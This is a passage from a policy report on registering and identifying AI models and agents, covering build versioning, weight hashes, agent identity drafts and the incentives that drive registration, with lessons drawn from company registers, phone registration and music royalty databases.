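The developer trains Heron a little further so that it flatters users less, then swaps in the new weights without telling anyone. Customers still see the name "Heron", but a new build number lets them tell which answers came before the change, provided the service sends the number with each answer. If the update raised a dangerous capability by more than the stated margin, perhaps the 20% that McKernon and colleagues suggested, Heron would need a new model code linked to the old one.

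**Fine-tuning.** The insurer trains build 2 on its own letters so that the model can answer claims. The insurer now decides how this version behaves, so complaints should go to the insurer first, and the version gets its own code, as a relabelled device does. The parent field links this version to Heron, as it would link a distilled model to its teacher. A model merged from several others would need several parents.

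The insurer's fine-tuning uses far too little compute to trigger a notice under the EU's rule for modified models, but the fine-tuned model can still have an identifier. Medical device manufacturers assign their own unique device identifiers (UDIs) within an approved system. The developer could likewise issue identifiers to its customers, without the insurer filing anything with the government.

To run the model on cheaper machines, the insurer quantises it, storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file from 140 gigabytes to 35. The EU's device rules treat a change made for operating efficiency as minor, so a new build number is normally enough. However, the rounding can make a model less accurate or less reliable at refusing dangerous requests, so the insurer should repeat its tests and request a new code if the results differ by more than the margin. If someone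 else quantised the model and published it, their version would need its own code whatever the test results, because they would be responsible for it.

When the insurer sells the model, the model keeps its number because the model itself hasn't changed. The registry adds the buyer to the record, ideally with a legal entity identifier (a standard code for companies) in case the buyer later changes its name. It cancels the insurer's key and accepts the buyer's. The insurer stays in the record with the dates of its ownership, so a complaint about a letter sent before the sale still reaches the company that sent it.

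Under US device rules, the identifier would change if the buyer put its own label on the product, because a device identifier includes the labeller. An AI register can avoid this by leaving the owner out of the code. If the insurer sells only a copy and keeps using its own, both companies run R3XPD, build 2, and the register needs to list both as operators.

### Hashes of the weights

Each build record could also contain a hash of the weights, which is a short string that a program calculates from the whole file. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

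Suppose somebody posts a file of weights on a model-sharing site under a false name. If the file's hash matches the one registered for KQ7M2, build 2, the file is an exact copy of that build. The site needs only the registered hash to check this, so the developer doesn't have to give the government its weights.

The method fails if the file changes at all. If a thief alters one of Heron's 70 billion parameters by a tiny amount, about half of the bits in the hash change, so the two hashes differ as much as those of unrelated models, even though the models behave almost identically. Fine-tuning, quantisation and saving the same parameters in a different file format can also change the hash. Hashing the parameters in a standard order would fix the format problem, but not the others. A match is therefore very strong evidence that two files are the same, but a mismatch is almost no evidence about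 whether one model comes from the other.

The hash of a model's weights can also stay the same when the model's behaviour changes. The developer might rewrite the hidden instructions that go before every conversation, or loosen the filter that blocks some answers, without changing the weights. A customer's fine-tuning is often a small extra file that the computer loads alongside the unchanged original weights. The build record should therefore have separate hashes for the weights, the instructions, the filter and any fine-tuning file.

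Users of an online service can't check any of this, because they never get the files. They depend on the identifier the service sends and on the lineage the registrant declares.

### Drake's permanent identities for agents

An agent can keep the same job and customers while its model, its tools and the computer it runs on change. Drake's draft of 27 October 2026 proposes a permanent identifier for such an agent. The proposal is an individual, experimental draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. Drake's listed organisation, 1id.com, also appears among the draft's implementations.

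Each agent gets a code of 20 random consonants, such as id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg. With 19 possible letters, there are 19²⁰ possible codes, or about 4×10²⁵. Drake leaves out vowels so that no code can spell a word, because people would register agents in bulk to collect attractive codes. The code doesn't include a date, owner or issuing company, so none of these can make it out of date. An agent may also have a readable name, such as "crusty", which can lapse but is never reassigned to another agent.

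The agent proves control by signing a fresh challenge with its secret key. A registrar (one of several competing companies that enrol agents) then issues an access token, for which the draft suggests a lifetime of about five minutes. Whoever receives the token must also check that the sender holds the matching key, so a thief who copies the code and the token can't use them without the key.

At the strongest levels of assurance, a security chip in a computer or a physical security token holds the key. Each device may only ever support one identity, so a thousand such identities require a thousand accepted devices, which makes fake crowds of agents expensive. Agents can also enrol with an ordinary software key, but the draft classes this as a lower level of assurance because software can make and copy keys freely.

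To replace a computer, its owner uses the old computer's key to approve the new one. The registry then adds the new device and permanently disables the old one in a single step, while the agent's code stays the same. A sale could probably work the same way. If the only device breaks and there is no backup, nobody can regain control of the code. Drake deliberately rules out recovery in this case so that thieves can't gain control by claiming to have lost a device. The code and its history still remain in the registry permanently.

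The scheme suits an agent that works for years but is a poor fit for instances that run for ten minutes, because an operator would have to buy a device for each strongly protected identity. It would be much cheaper to give each operator one identity and use the host's logs to track the instances.

A bigger problem for an official register is that the draft forbids the central record from including the operator's contact details or the agent's capabilities or certifications. Other services may store these under the agent's code, but a tenant with a forged eviction notice could look up the code and still not learn whom to sue. The record also has no field for the underlying model, so it would not show that an operator had switched models.

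Drake also gives no authority the power to cancel an identity. Banks and websites can refuse an agent, and the governing body can suspend a registrar, but only the agent's own key can retire the code. This protects agents from a corrupt or careless registry. A government that wants to suspend a dangerous agent's registration would need a separate status record that banks and websites check. It could still use Drake's permanent code and proof of control, and pass a law requiring the record to name the operator.

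### AgentHub and stable links

An agent's record also has to point to things such as its model, tools and data. Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) say in *AgentHub*, a research proposal with a working prototype, that these lack stable identifiers, which makes links between registries fragile.

Suppose an agent's record links to Heron's page on a model-sharing site. If the developer renames its account, the link may stop working. If a stranger then takes the old account name and uploads another model as "Heron", the link may lead to the wrong model without any error message. A link to KQ7M2, build 2 would still work after the renaming, and software could use the hash to check that it had found the right weights.

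Pautsch and colleagues propose that each agent publish a signed, machine-readable list of the models, tools, datasets and services it depends on. They suggest identifiers modeled on package URLs, which software developers already use to identify a package by its source, name and version. These are easy to adopt because existing tools can read them. But they include names, so a registry would still need a rule against reusing a name after its owner gives it up.

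The prototype ties test results to a particular version, so that a developer can't present last year's safety test as evidence about this year's agent. It also logs each agent's status in a record that people can add to but not edit. The paper calls for statuses such as active, deprecated, retired and revoked, each with a date and a reason, and for search results to take them into account by default.

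The paper supports this with the example of left-pad, a tiny package on the npm registry. When its author removed it in 2016, thousands of projects that depended on it stopped working. An agent that depends on a withdrawn model could fail in the same way, or keep using a copy that nobody maintains. If the registry keeps the old entry and marks it as revoked, the agent's software can find out why the model was withdrawn and stop using it.

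Pautsch and colleagues designed AgentHub for developers who want to find and reuse agents. They base their case for stable identifiers on experience with software registries and do not count how many links between agent registries break. Even so, adopting their proposal early would take little work. A register that opens with a few hundred models can give each a permanent code in an afternoon. Changing the numbering after millions of agents have stored the old links would mean correcting records that belong to thousands of companies.

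## What makes people register

A permanent identifier is useful only for models and agents that somebody has registered. Whether a company registers depends mostly on what filing costs it and what happens if it doesn't file. As a rough rule, it files when:

cost of filing < (chance of detection × fine) + benefit of being listed + business lost if others refuse to deal with it

The burdens of registering include any fee, the time it takes to fill in the form, and the consequences of being visible to the authorities, such as a tax bill or an inspection. The rule assumes that the company knows about the duty to register and weighs up whether to comply. This is reasonable for a frontier lab with a legal department, but many small businesses miss deadlines because they never heard of them.

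Governments have tried to increase each term on the right-hand side. The most effective method seems to be a registration condition, a rule requiring third parties such as banks to refuse to deal with anyone or anything unregistered.

### New York's fine

A large frontier developer that doesn't file in New York faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year. That is 0.073% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold where the duty to file starts, and less than 0.002% for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

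Filing could cost a developer more than the fine for not filing. New York's Act makes large developers share the cost of administering it. If that cost were $5 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would pay $1 million, nearly three times the yearly fine of $365,000. The legislature removed most of the incentive not to file by letting the state's AI office collect an amount equal to the unpaid share on top of the fine. A developer caught after a year would then owe $1.365 million, so not filing would save money on average only if the chance of being caught were below about 73%.

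The chance of being caught for not registering is close to 100% for OpenAI or Anthropic, because everyone knows they train frontier models. It is lower for a company whose training compute is near the threshold, since few outsiders can tell whether it has to register.

The Act also has larger penalties. When Governor Hochul signed the first version, her office described fines for failing to submit required reports or making false statements, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A missing disclosure statement might count as a violation, but even $3 million is only 0.6% of $500 million. The EU could fine a company of that size up to €15 million for not registering a high-risk system.

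The ban on operating without a filing probably matters more than any of these fines. The section that contains the ban sets only money penalties for breaking it. But New York's attorney general has a general power to ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law, and a lab that served New Yorkers every day without a filing would be an obvious target. A court order to stop would cost the lab its New York revenue. Many business contracts also require suppliers to comply with the law, so customers might have grounds to cancel. Nobody can test any of this before the duty to file begins in January 2027.

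### The Corporate Transparency Act

The United States tried a much harsher fine with its register of company owners. Criminals use shell companies, which exist only on paper, to hide who receives their money. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, to build a register of beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it.

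FinCEN expected 32,556,929 companies to report, according to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), an audit for Congress. That figure excludes 23 exempt categories, such as banks and listed companies, most of which already report to a regulator. Filing was free, but a company that deliberately failed to file risked a penalty of $591 a day, and its managers risked prison. For a business with $500,000 in revenue, a year of this penalty would equal 43% of revenue. That share is about 590 times the share that New York's fine would take from a developer at the state's revenue threshold.

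The website opened in January 2024, and companies that already existed had until 1 January 2025 to file.

| Date | Reports filed | Share of expected companies |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 6.5 million | 20% |
| 3 December 2024 | About 10 million | 31% |
| 16 January 2025 | 14.5 million | 45% |
| 31 December 2025 | More than 16 million | 49% |

These shares are probably a little too high, because some reports may be updates from companies that had already filed. The Tax Adviser's *BOI update* gives the November figure and notes that many of the filers were new companies with tighter deadlines. Most older companies had not yet filed.

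On 3 December 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked the law nationwide in a case brought by Texas Top Cop Shop. Companies kept filing. CFO Brew (2025) reported nearly 4.5 million filings between that day and 16 January, about 800,000 of them after New Year. Many accountants had presumably prepared the forms already, and the duty could return at short notice. An appeals court restored the duty on 23 December and suspended it again three days later.

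The Supreme Court lifted the Texas order in January 2025. However, a second Texas judge had issued a separate order, so FinCEN said that companies still did not have to file (Compliance Cohort, *FinCEN Provides Update Regarding BOI Reporting*, 2025). After that order was also lifted, FinCEN set a new deadline of 21 March (Pinner, *FinCEN Sets March Deadline For Corporate Transparency Act*, 2025). Before that date, FinCEN (2025) announced that it would not fine anyone for missing the deadline.

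The government then removed the duty for more than 99% of the companies that had been required to report, leaving about 20,000 foreign ones. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim rule published on 26 March, exempted all domestic companies and let foreign companies leave out any American owners. Treasury said the purpose was to reduce the burden on businesses.

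The Act is therefore weak evidence about how well fines work, because the deadline never took full effect for most companies, but it is much better evidence about exemptions. By the end of 2025, foreign companies had filed about 15,000 reports, according to the Treasury's internal watchdog (Treasury OIG, 2026). That is about 75% of the 20,000 companies still in scope, compared with about half before the exemption. The register had improved by the usual measure, the share of covered companies that file, even though the law now applied to only 0.06% of the companies it originally covered.

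The exemption is also easy to exploit. GAO says a foreigner can generally form an American company the same way a resident does. A money launderer abroad can therefore avoid reporting by forming a company in a US state instead of registering a foreign one there. State records often name a company's managers, who may not be the people who own or control it.

A federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge to the Corporate Transparency Act itself in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025). In May 2026 GAO recommended that Treasury identify ways to deal with the risks of the exemption, but Treasury disagreed.

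On 11 August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced a final rule that made the exemption permanent. FinCEN would also delete the information it already held about Americans. The rule took effect three days later, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues (2026). If FinCEN deletes the information, a later government that revives the reporting duty will have to start almost from nothing.

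Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October. They argue that Treasury effectively rewrote the law by exempting nearly everyone Congress meant to cover, and they have asked the court to stop the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) says it is unclear whether the deletion has begun. American companies remain exempt for now.

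Congress had allowed Treasury to exempt more types of company if it found that their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful against crime, and if the attorney general and the homeland security secretary agreed. An AI law with a similar clause could lose most of its registrants without a vote in the legislature. Legislators could prevent this by listing all exemptions in the statute, or by making any new exemption expire after a year unless they approve it.

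Few businesses depended on the register, which probably also hurt it. Under a separate rule from 2016, banks had to ask a company for its owners' names when it opened an account, whether or not it had filed with FinCEN. If banks had relied on the register instead, they would have had a reason to defend it.

### No identifier, no trade

A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company. Regulators created the system after the 2008 financial crisis, during which they had struggled to work out who would lose money when the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. A company pays a fee, often under €100, and renews the code every year.

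From 3 January 2018, EU rules barred investment firms from carrying out most trades for a corporate client without a legal entity identifier (LEI). The number of LEIs worldwide had taken more than four years to reach about 480,000 at the end of 2016. It then rose to about 975,000 by the end of 2017 and passed 1.3 million during 2018. Other countries were also introducing LEI rules, so the EU deadline doesn't explain all of the growth, but the timing suggests that it was the main cause.

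A pension fund that trades shares every week has good reason to register, because the fee is trivial compared with losing access to the market. Authorities didn't have to find the funds that hadn't registered, because the funds' own brokers pressed them to register.

Many clients still left getting a code until very late. Two weeks before the deadline, the EU's markets regulator allowed a six-month transition, during which a firm could trade for a client that had no code if it had first collected the documents to apply for one on the client's behalf. This let trading for these clients continue without dropping the code requirement, and it made brokers do the paperwork.

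Renewals went much worse, and by the mid-2020s companies had let more than a third of the codes lapse. The EU rule requires an investment firm to keep its own code renewed, but the firm only has to check that a client's code exists and belongs to that client. A lapsed code still passes this check, so the client has little reason to pay to renew it. An AI register could avoid this by having buyers' software check the date of the last confirmation as well as the number.

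The condition also had little effect on companies that don't trade financial instruments such as bonds, because they lose nothing by not having an LEI. In 2019 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, found that well under a tenth of eligible entities in its member countries had one.

### Pakistan's unregistered phones

Pakistan made registration a condition of mobile service for its whole population. Its telecoms regulator compares the IMEI (identifying number) of every phone on the country's networks with a register of approved devices. When an unregistered phone first connects with a local SIM card, the owner gets a text message and has 60 days to register it and pay import tax. If the owner doesn't, the networks block the phone.

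Before the regulator began blocking phones in January 2019, it automatically registered those already in use so that millions of people would not suddenly lose service. Recorded commercial imports rose from about 17 million phones in 2018 to 28 million in 2019. Much of the increase was probably phones that would otherwise have been smuggled in, though the import figures don't measure how much. The regulator also reported that the system identified about 26 million fake or replica phones and blocked more than 650,000 copied IMEIs.

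The main cost falls on owners, because registration triggers the tax. The tax on a top-range iPhone has exceeded 100,000 rupees (about $350), several months' wages for many Pakistanis. Some owners avoid it by having a repair shop overwrite an expensive phone's IMEI with one from a cheap registered handset, a practice known locally as "patching". Others carry two phones and connect the unregistered one to the internet through the registered one. In the early months, traders also misused the allowance that let travellers bring in one phone duty-free.

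No published figure gives the share of phones that escape this way. The pattern fits the decision rule, though, because owners of cheap phones had little tax to pay and a working phone to lose, while owners of expensive ones could save hundreds of dollars by cheating. An AI registry that charged heavily for registration or required demanding tests would create a similar market for false numbers.

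### What registration can buy

US copyright law encourages registration mainly by offering benefits. An author owns the copyright in a book as soon as she writes it, and registration is voluntary. But the owner of an American work generally can't sue anyone for copying it until the Copyright Office has registered it or refused to. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that applying is not enough.

Early registration also increases what a copyright owner can collect after winning a lawsuit. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 per work without proof of actual loss, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. It can also make the infringer pay the owner's legal fees. Owners usually qualify for these awards and fees only if they registered before the copying began or within three months of publication.

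Suppose a company uses a photograph without paying the $500 it should have. A photographer who registered late might recover little more than that, which is less than a lawyer would charge. A photographer who paid about $50 to register in time can threaten a claim large enough for a lawyer to take the case.

Anthropic's 2025 copyright settlement shows how much registration can matter. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A book qualified only if someone had registered its copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies. Some were duplicates, but many authors got nothing because nobody had registered their books in time.

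Even with these rewards, owners never register most copyrighted works, because few expect to sue over something like a holiday photo. This does little harm in copyright, where registration exists to help owners enforce their rights. The same gap would be serious in an AI register, because the people the government most wants to register are those who expect others to sue them.

Werbach would therefore offer limited liability to deployers who register their AI agents. If an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, its deployer faces an expected cost of $100,000 a year. If registration capped liability at $1 million, that would fall to $10,000, so registering would be worth $90,000 a year. A court could remove the cap if the deployer abused it, for example by registering a trading agent as a calendar assistant. The register would also give insurers information they need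 to set premiums, and Werbach hopes that registration and insurance would then sustain each other without a government mandate.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar exchange for frontier developers. Those that opt in to certification by private bodies would get protection from liability when customers misuse their models. This could be very valuable to a lab that expects lawsuits.

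Without compulsory insurance or a bond, the victims in the $10 million example would bear $9 million of the loss. Such offers also appeal only to deployers with something to lose. A fraudster who runs agents from rented machines under a false name already avoids liability by being hard to find, and registration would take that advantage away.

### Who could refuse unregistered AI

McKernon and colleagues would enforce their model registry mainly by requiring third parties to use only registered models. They cite rules that make banks check customers' identities, pharmacies check that prescriptions come from licensed practitioners, and employers check workers' right to work. Fines on developers, set as a share of turnover, would be a backup. They expect the requirement on third parties to work best between businesses, because prosecuting everyone who uses an unregistered chatbot would waste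 public money.

Hadfield adds that this would bring in foreign developers too. A lab in another country can ignore a US fine, but it can't sell to American companies that would face penalties for buying.

Several kinds of business could do the checking, and each would miss somebody.

| Who refuses | What they can check | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies that sell access to models | Whether each model they sell has a current entry, and whether its file matches the registered hash | Developers that sell directly |
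| Cloud companies that rent out machines | Who the customer is, but rarely which model is running | Customers who load an unregistered model themselves; owners of their own computers |
| App stores | The registration number an app declares | Websites and software sold directly |
| Payment networks | Who holds the account, and the agent's code if the agent shows one | Agents using their owner's card details, or cryptocurrency |
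| Public buyers | The registration number in a bid or contract | Developers that don't sell to governments |

Public buyers are the easiest place to start, because a government can often set conditions for its own contracts without a new law. American companies already have to register in a federal database before they can win most federal contracts. If a developer with $500 million in annual revenue earned 5% of it from public bodies, losing those contracts would cost it $25 million a year, about 68 times New York's yearly fine. Cloud companies that sell access to models should come next, because a handful of them serve a large share of business customers and they already decide which models to offer.

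A buyer also needs to know whether a model has to be registered. McKernon and colleagues would not require a check for models below the registry's thresholds, but a hospital cannot measure how much compute went into a model. If it finds no entry, it cannot tell whether the developer is breaking the law or is exempt. McKernon and colleagues suggest that developers could guarantee in their contracts that a model is either registered or exempt. It would be simpler to let developers file a free entry recording the exemption, so that the hospital's software could refuse any model without an entry. The EU requires a similar entry for systems that providers consider exempt from its high-risk rules.

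Hadfield suggests that software might check a model's status each time it sends the model a request. This would catch a suspended registration within seconds, but a hospital could lose its AI tools whenever the registry's website went down. Software could instead store the last status it received for a day and receive emergency suspensions through a faster channel.

Third-party checks can also fail when they confirm only that a record exists. E-Verify, the American system for verifying a worker's right to work, checks the details a worker gives against government records. A 2009 evaluation for the government estimated that E-Verify wrongly cleared about 54% of the unauthorised workers it checked, mostly because they used someone else's identity. A dishonest reseller could quote a registered model's number while running another model. Cloud companies that hold the model file can compare its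 hash with the registered one, but most other buyers have to trust the reseller.

*AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June by US senator Mark Warner (2026), would require platforms with more than 50 million American customers to admit agents that shop, post or manage accounts for users on the same terms as the users themselves. To get this access, the company offering the agent would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which could let it register by vouching for itself. The FTC could later remove companies from the register if their agents broke the bill's duties, which include protecting users' data and following users' instructions.

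This combines two terms of the decision rule, because registration would give an agent access to platforms that might otherwise keep it out. However, the draft allows platforms to refuse an unregistered provider's agents but doesn't require them to, so a platform that profits from those agents could still admit them. The draft also counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers. A student who built a shopping agent for personal use would have to register, just as Amazon would, and that would be tolerable only if the form took a few minutes.

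Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it is pending in a Senate committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. Such an agent doesn't need the special interface, so its maker has much less reason to register. Platforms would have to detect and block these agents for the condition to work.

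*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that requiring registration from the start covers more agents than imposing it once they are in wide use, because more unregistered agents appear every month without the rule. A business also risks little by turning away unregistered agents while they are rare, but it could lose many customers if most agents were unregistered. McKernon and colleagues would start the checks 6 to 12 months after the registry opens, to give buyers time to learn the rules. Alternatively, just as Pakistan automatically registered existing phones, hosting companies could register the operators they already know before anyone starts refusing the rest.

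### Large firms and open-weight models

One objection to these conditions is that they would entrench large firms. A start-up's founder has to do paperwork that Google can assign to a lawyer. Cautious buyers might also refuse to buy from a small developer whose entry is late or looks unusual, even if the law allows it.

The strength of this objection depends on what registration requires. If the form asks only for facts the developer already has, completing it takes perhaps a few days' work, and New York's revenue threshold would spare most start-ups even that. If an entry requires a safety evaluation that costs millions, the objection is strong, and the scheme has become a licence. Under New York's cost-sharing, an equal split would charge a developer with $600 million in revenue as much as one with $60 billion, so the state should divide the bill by revenue.

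Processing delays could do more damage than fees. A start-up might run out of money if it waits three months for a registration number and its customers must refuse to deal with it until then. The registry should issue a number as soon as it receives a complete form and check the details afterwards. Warner's draft is unclear on this point, since it requires registration before an agent gets access but gives the FTC up to 180 days to evaluate the filing.

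Large platforms could also use the checks against competitors. A shopping site with its own agent would benefit from finding faults in other companies' agents. To prevent this, Warner's draft would require platforms to offer access on fair terms and to report to the FTC whenever they turn an agent away on security or privacy grounds.

Another objection is that strict conditions would push users towards unregistered open-weight models, which they can run without dealing with any of the businesses in the table. Hadfield left open whether a company should have to check registration when it runs a downloaded model only for its own work. She considered the question less urgent because open-weight models were still considerably smaller than GPT-4. This was already doubtful when she wrote, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken roughly twice as much compute to train as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.

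The developer of an open-weight model can register it once, and every company that downloads the model can then use the same entry and check a hash to confirm that it has the right file. The condition would drive users away from registered models only if registration made those models cost more or work less well, and a short form is unlikely to do either.

A foreign lab that publishes its weights for free is a harder case. It has no sales to lose, no reason to fear the fine and little to gain from being listed, so under the decision rule it won't register. The law could instead make the first company that sells access to the model in the country responsible for the entry, as medical device rules do with importers. That company would know less than the developer about the training data and compute, so some fields would have to be marked "unknown". But it could provide the hash of the weights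 file, the developer's name and a contact who will respond.

This still leaves companies that download the model and run it on their own machines. A bank or hospital would probably comply with a duty to check that a model is registered, because inspectors already visit it and could ask which models it uses. A small firm with one server would have almost no chance of being caught, and a person at home even less. To reduce this group, a government could ask the sites that distribute the weights to show each model's registration status next to the download button, which would at least inform honest users.

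## Linking registers kept by different bodies

A developer may have to file with New York, Illinois, the EU and China, and an official who finds it in one register may be unable to find it in the others, even if it has filed with all of them. The music business has had this problem for decades. Record companies, publishers and songwriters' societies all keep registers, yet streaming services built up more than $400 million in royalties they couldn't pay because they couldn't match songs to their owners.

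### Two codes for one song

A recorded song involves two copyrights, one in the composition (the melody and words) and one in the recording. Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You", and Whitney Houston recorded it in 1992. When somebody streams Houston's version, her record company earns money for the recording and Parton's side for the composition.

The International Standard Recording Code (ISRC) identifies Whitney Houston's recording of "I Will Always Love You", and the International Standard Musical Work Code (ISWC) identifies Dolly Parton's composition. A popular composition may have hundreds of recordings, each with a different ISRC. Neither code contains the other, so somebody has to enter the link between each recording and its composition.

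A streaming service gets the ISRC along with the sound file, so it knows which record company to pay. To pay the songwriter, it also needs the link between the recording and the composition. If the record company releases the song before the writers have agreed on their shares, that link may not exist yet, and the service then owes money without knowing whom to pay.

Many recordings can be impossible to trace to a songwriter even when both registers are nearly complete. Suppose 95% of recordings and 95% of compositions are registered, but only 80% of the matching pairs are linked. If the gaps are unrelated, only about 72% of recordings (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80) can be traced to a songwriter.

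The opposite problem is two people claiming the same share. Songwriters' societies grew up country by country, with PRS in Britain, SACEM in France and ASCAP in the United States. Complete Music Update notes that they generally licensed music only at home until digital services wanted licences for many countries at once. A London publisher's society and the publisher's American partner may now register the same half of a song for the US. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) collects streaming royalties for songwriters in the United States. Its newsletter, *Quarter Note Q3 2025* (2025), reports that registrations from foreign societies sometimes conflict with American publishers' existing claims. The MLC may hold the money until the claimants agree, so an extra entry can delay a payment as a missing one does.

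### The Global Repertoire Database

The industry tried to solve both problems with a single database. PRS for Music's *PRS Music issues GRD statement* describes the Global Repertoire Database as a planned central, authoritative source of information about all musical works worldwide. Music Industry Newsletter (2013) describes a working group of 14 organisations, including societies, publishers and digital services. Nearly 30 companies took part, and they planned to start building the technology in mid-2013.

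The project collapsed a year later. Music Week reported that the societies had fallen out over funding, after spending about £8 million of publishers' and songwriters' money since 2008. Music Ally's *PRS disappointed at Global Repertoire Database collapse* (2014) says the societies that withdrew future funding included PRS, ASCAP, SACEM and those of Canada, Italy and Spain. PRS said it was disappointed but still believed in a single place to register songs.

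Participants and the trade press gave several reasons besides the money already spent:

- Groups of societies were building shared databases of their own, which Complete Music Update called "mini-GRDs", so they would have paid twice.
- Some sources told of societies that feared losing revenue if a more efficient system cut their operating costs, according to Hypebot, which also mentions a possible dispute over who would control the database.
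- Pierre Mossiat, who runs a music publisher, says in RightsTech's *Independent publishers fight against market concentration* that the project was probably too fast and too expensive for the societies.

The fear of lost revenue is the least certain of these, since it comes from unnamed sources, but the project's forecasts make it plausible. Hypebot reports expected running costs of €6.4–11.6 million a year and savings of 0.7–1% of global royalty revenue. Societies collected roughly €7 billion a year for music at the time, so the savings would have been about €50–70 million, at least four times the running costs. But societies pay for their administration by keeping part of the royalties they collect, so if administration became cheaper, songwriters and publishers could demand that the societies keep less.

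The societies could therefore end a project whose benefits would have gone largely to others. Each departure also raised the price for the rest. If ten societies split €9 million a year equally and six leave, the annual share of each remaining society rises from €900,000 to €2.25 million.

### What a legal mandate changed

In the United States, Congress required a central database for one type of royalty. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 created a single licence that lets a streaming or download service use any composition, and it required a body to run the licence and keep a public database of owners. The Copyright Office gave the job to the Mechanical Licensing Collective in 2019, and it began collecting royalties in January 2021.

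Streaming services pay its costs through a compulsory yearly charge, which The MLC's *Annual Report 2025* puts at $41.4 million for 2026. In return, the licence protects them from lawsuits over songs whose owners they can't find. Songwriters and publishers join for free. No society can bring down the database by withdrawing its money, as happened in 2014.

The Act also encouraged services to hand over royalties from 2007 to 2020 that they had been unable to pay. Billboard's *The MLC Receives Over $424M in Unmatched 'Black Box' Streaming Royalties* gives the total in February 2021 as $424,384,787. The Collective later put it at about $427 million from 21 services. The total fell to $397 million after a tribunal settled the royalty rates for 2018–2020. By June 2026, after five years of work, the Collective had paid out 59.6% of this money and still held about $161 million.

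The MLC has matched a much larger share of newer royalties. Its *July 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026) reports that it has matched over 92% of royalties, by value, to a registered song for all periods since January 2021. The MLC's *2025 Annual Royalty Recap* reports that $614.9 million was still waiting to be paid out in February 2026, of which $328.2 million was unmatched.

The match rate makes the database look more complete than it is, because a song can be in the database while one of its writers has never claimed a share. Services reported about $3.5 billion in royalties for 2021 to 2024. This is what had happened to the money by March 2026:

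| Status | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | 3,020 | 86.4% |
| No match to a registered song | 253 | 7.2% |
| Song matched, but nobody has claimed the share | 204 | 5.8% |
| On hold, for example because of a dispute | 20 | 0.6% |

Measuring by value also favours hits, which earn the most and are easiest to match. By the end of 2025 the Collective had given music distributors data on more than 6.6 million unmatched recordings, many of which must have earned very little. A register of AI models that weighted each model by revenue could report a similarly high figure while missing thousands of small models.

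The law did not improve the information that comes with new songs. The Collective matches about 84% of a month's royalties when it first processes them, and this figure stayed between 83% and 85% in every year from 2021 to 2025, although the database had grown to 52 million songs. The improvement to 92% comes from going back over old data as owners register and staff find new links. Songwriters still don't have to register, and record companies still don't have to supply a composition's code before releasing a song.

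The Collective does look for missing owners. In 2025 it enrolled more than 220 people and companies for whom it was holding money, and paid them nearly $4 million. But some of its members could gain if it found fewer owners. The Collective says that from April 2027 it will start sharing out unclaimed royalties among other songs in proportion to what those songs earned, so the publishers of the biggest hits will get the most.

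The Collective's mandate also applies only in the United States and covers only one kind of royalty. ASCAP and its competitors still collect separately when a radio station plays the same song. The Copyright Office renewed the mandate in 2026 but recommended that the Collective improve its database tools and its disclosure of match rates, as Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation* reports.

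### Three ways to connect registers

Governments that want to combine their records on AI can build one central register, keep separate registers that use the same identifier, or keep separate registers and build a common search index over them.

| Design | Who pays | Who can leave | How to find a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central register | Registrants, users or taxpayers, as the law decides; otherwise volunteers | Nobody, if a law requires filing; any funder, if not | Compare each new entry with the existing ones before accepting it |
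| Separate registers with a shared identifier | Each body pays for its own register, and registrants usually pay for the code | Any body, without disabling the others' registers | Look for the same code in two registers |
| Separate registers with a common index | Each body pays for its own register, and somebody has to fund the index | Any body, by no longer sending its data | Compare names and addresses, then have a person check the likely matches |

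A central register catches duplicates best, because a clerk can reject a second entry on the day it arrives, but it is also the hardest kind to agree on. The Global Repertoire Database and the Mechanical Licensing Collective had similar aims. The main difference was that Congress decided who would pay for the Collective.

A shared identifier needs much less cooperation than converting between each body's own numbers. If five bodies each use their own numbers, they need ten conversion tables to connect every pair of registers, and twenty bodies would need 190. With a shared identifier, each body only has to add one field to its form. This fails if registrants leave the field blank, or if one company obtains two identifiers.

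An index can link registers as they are, but it produces more errors than a common identifier. For example, "Orion AI Ltd" in London and "Orion AI Inc" in Delaware may belong to the same group or be unrelated. The EU combines the two methods for company registers. Since 2017, people have been able to search the national registers through one website, and each company has its own code in a common European format.

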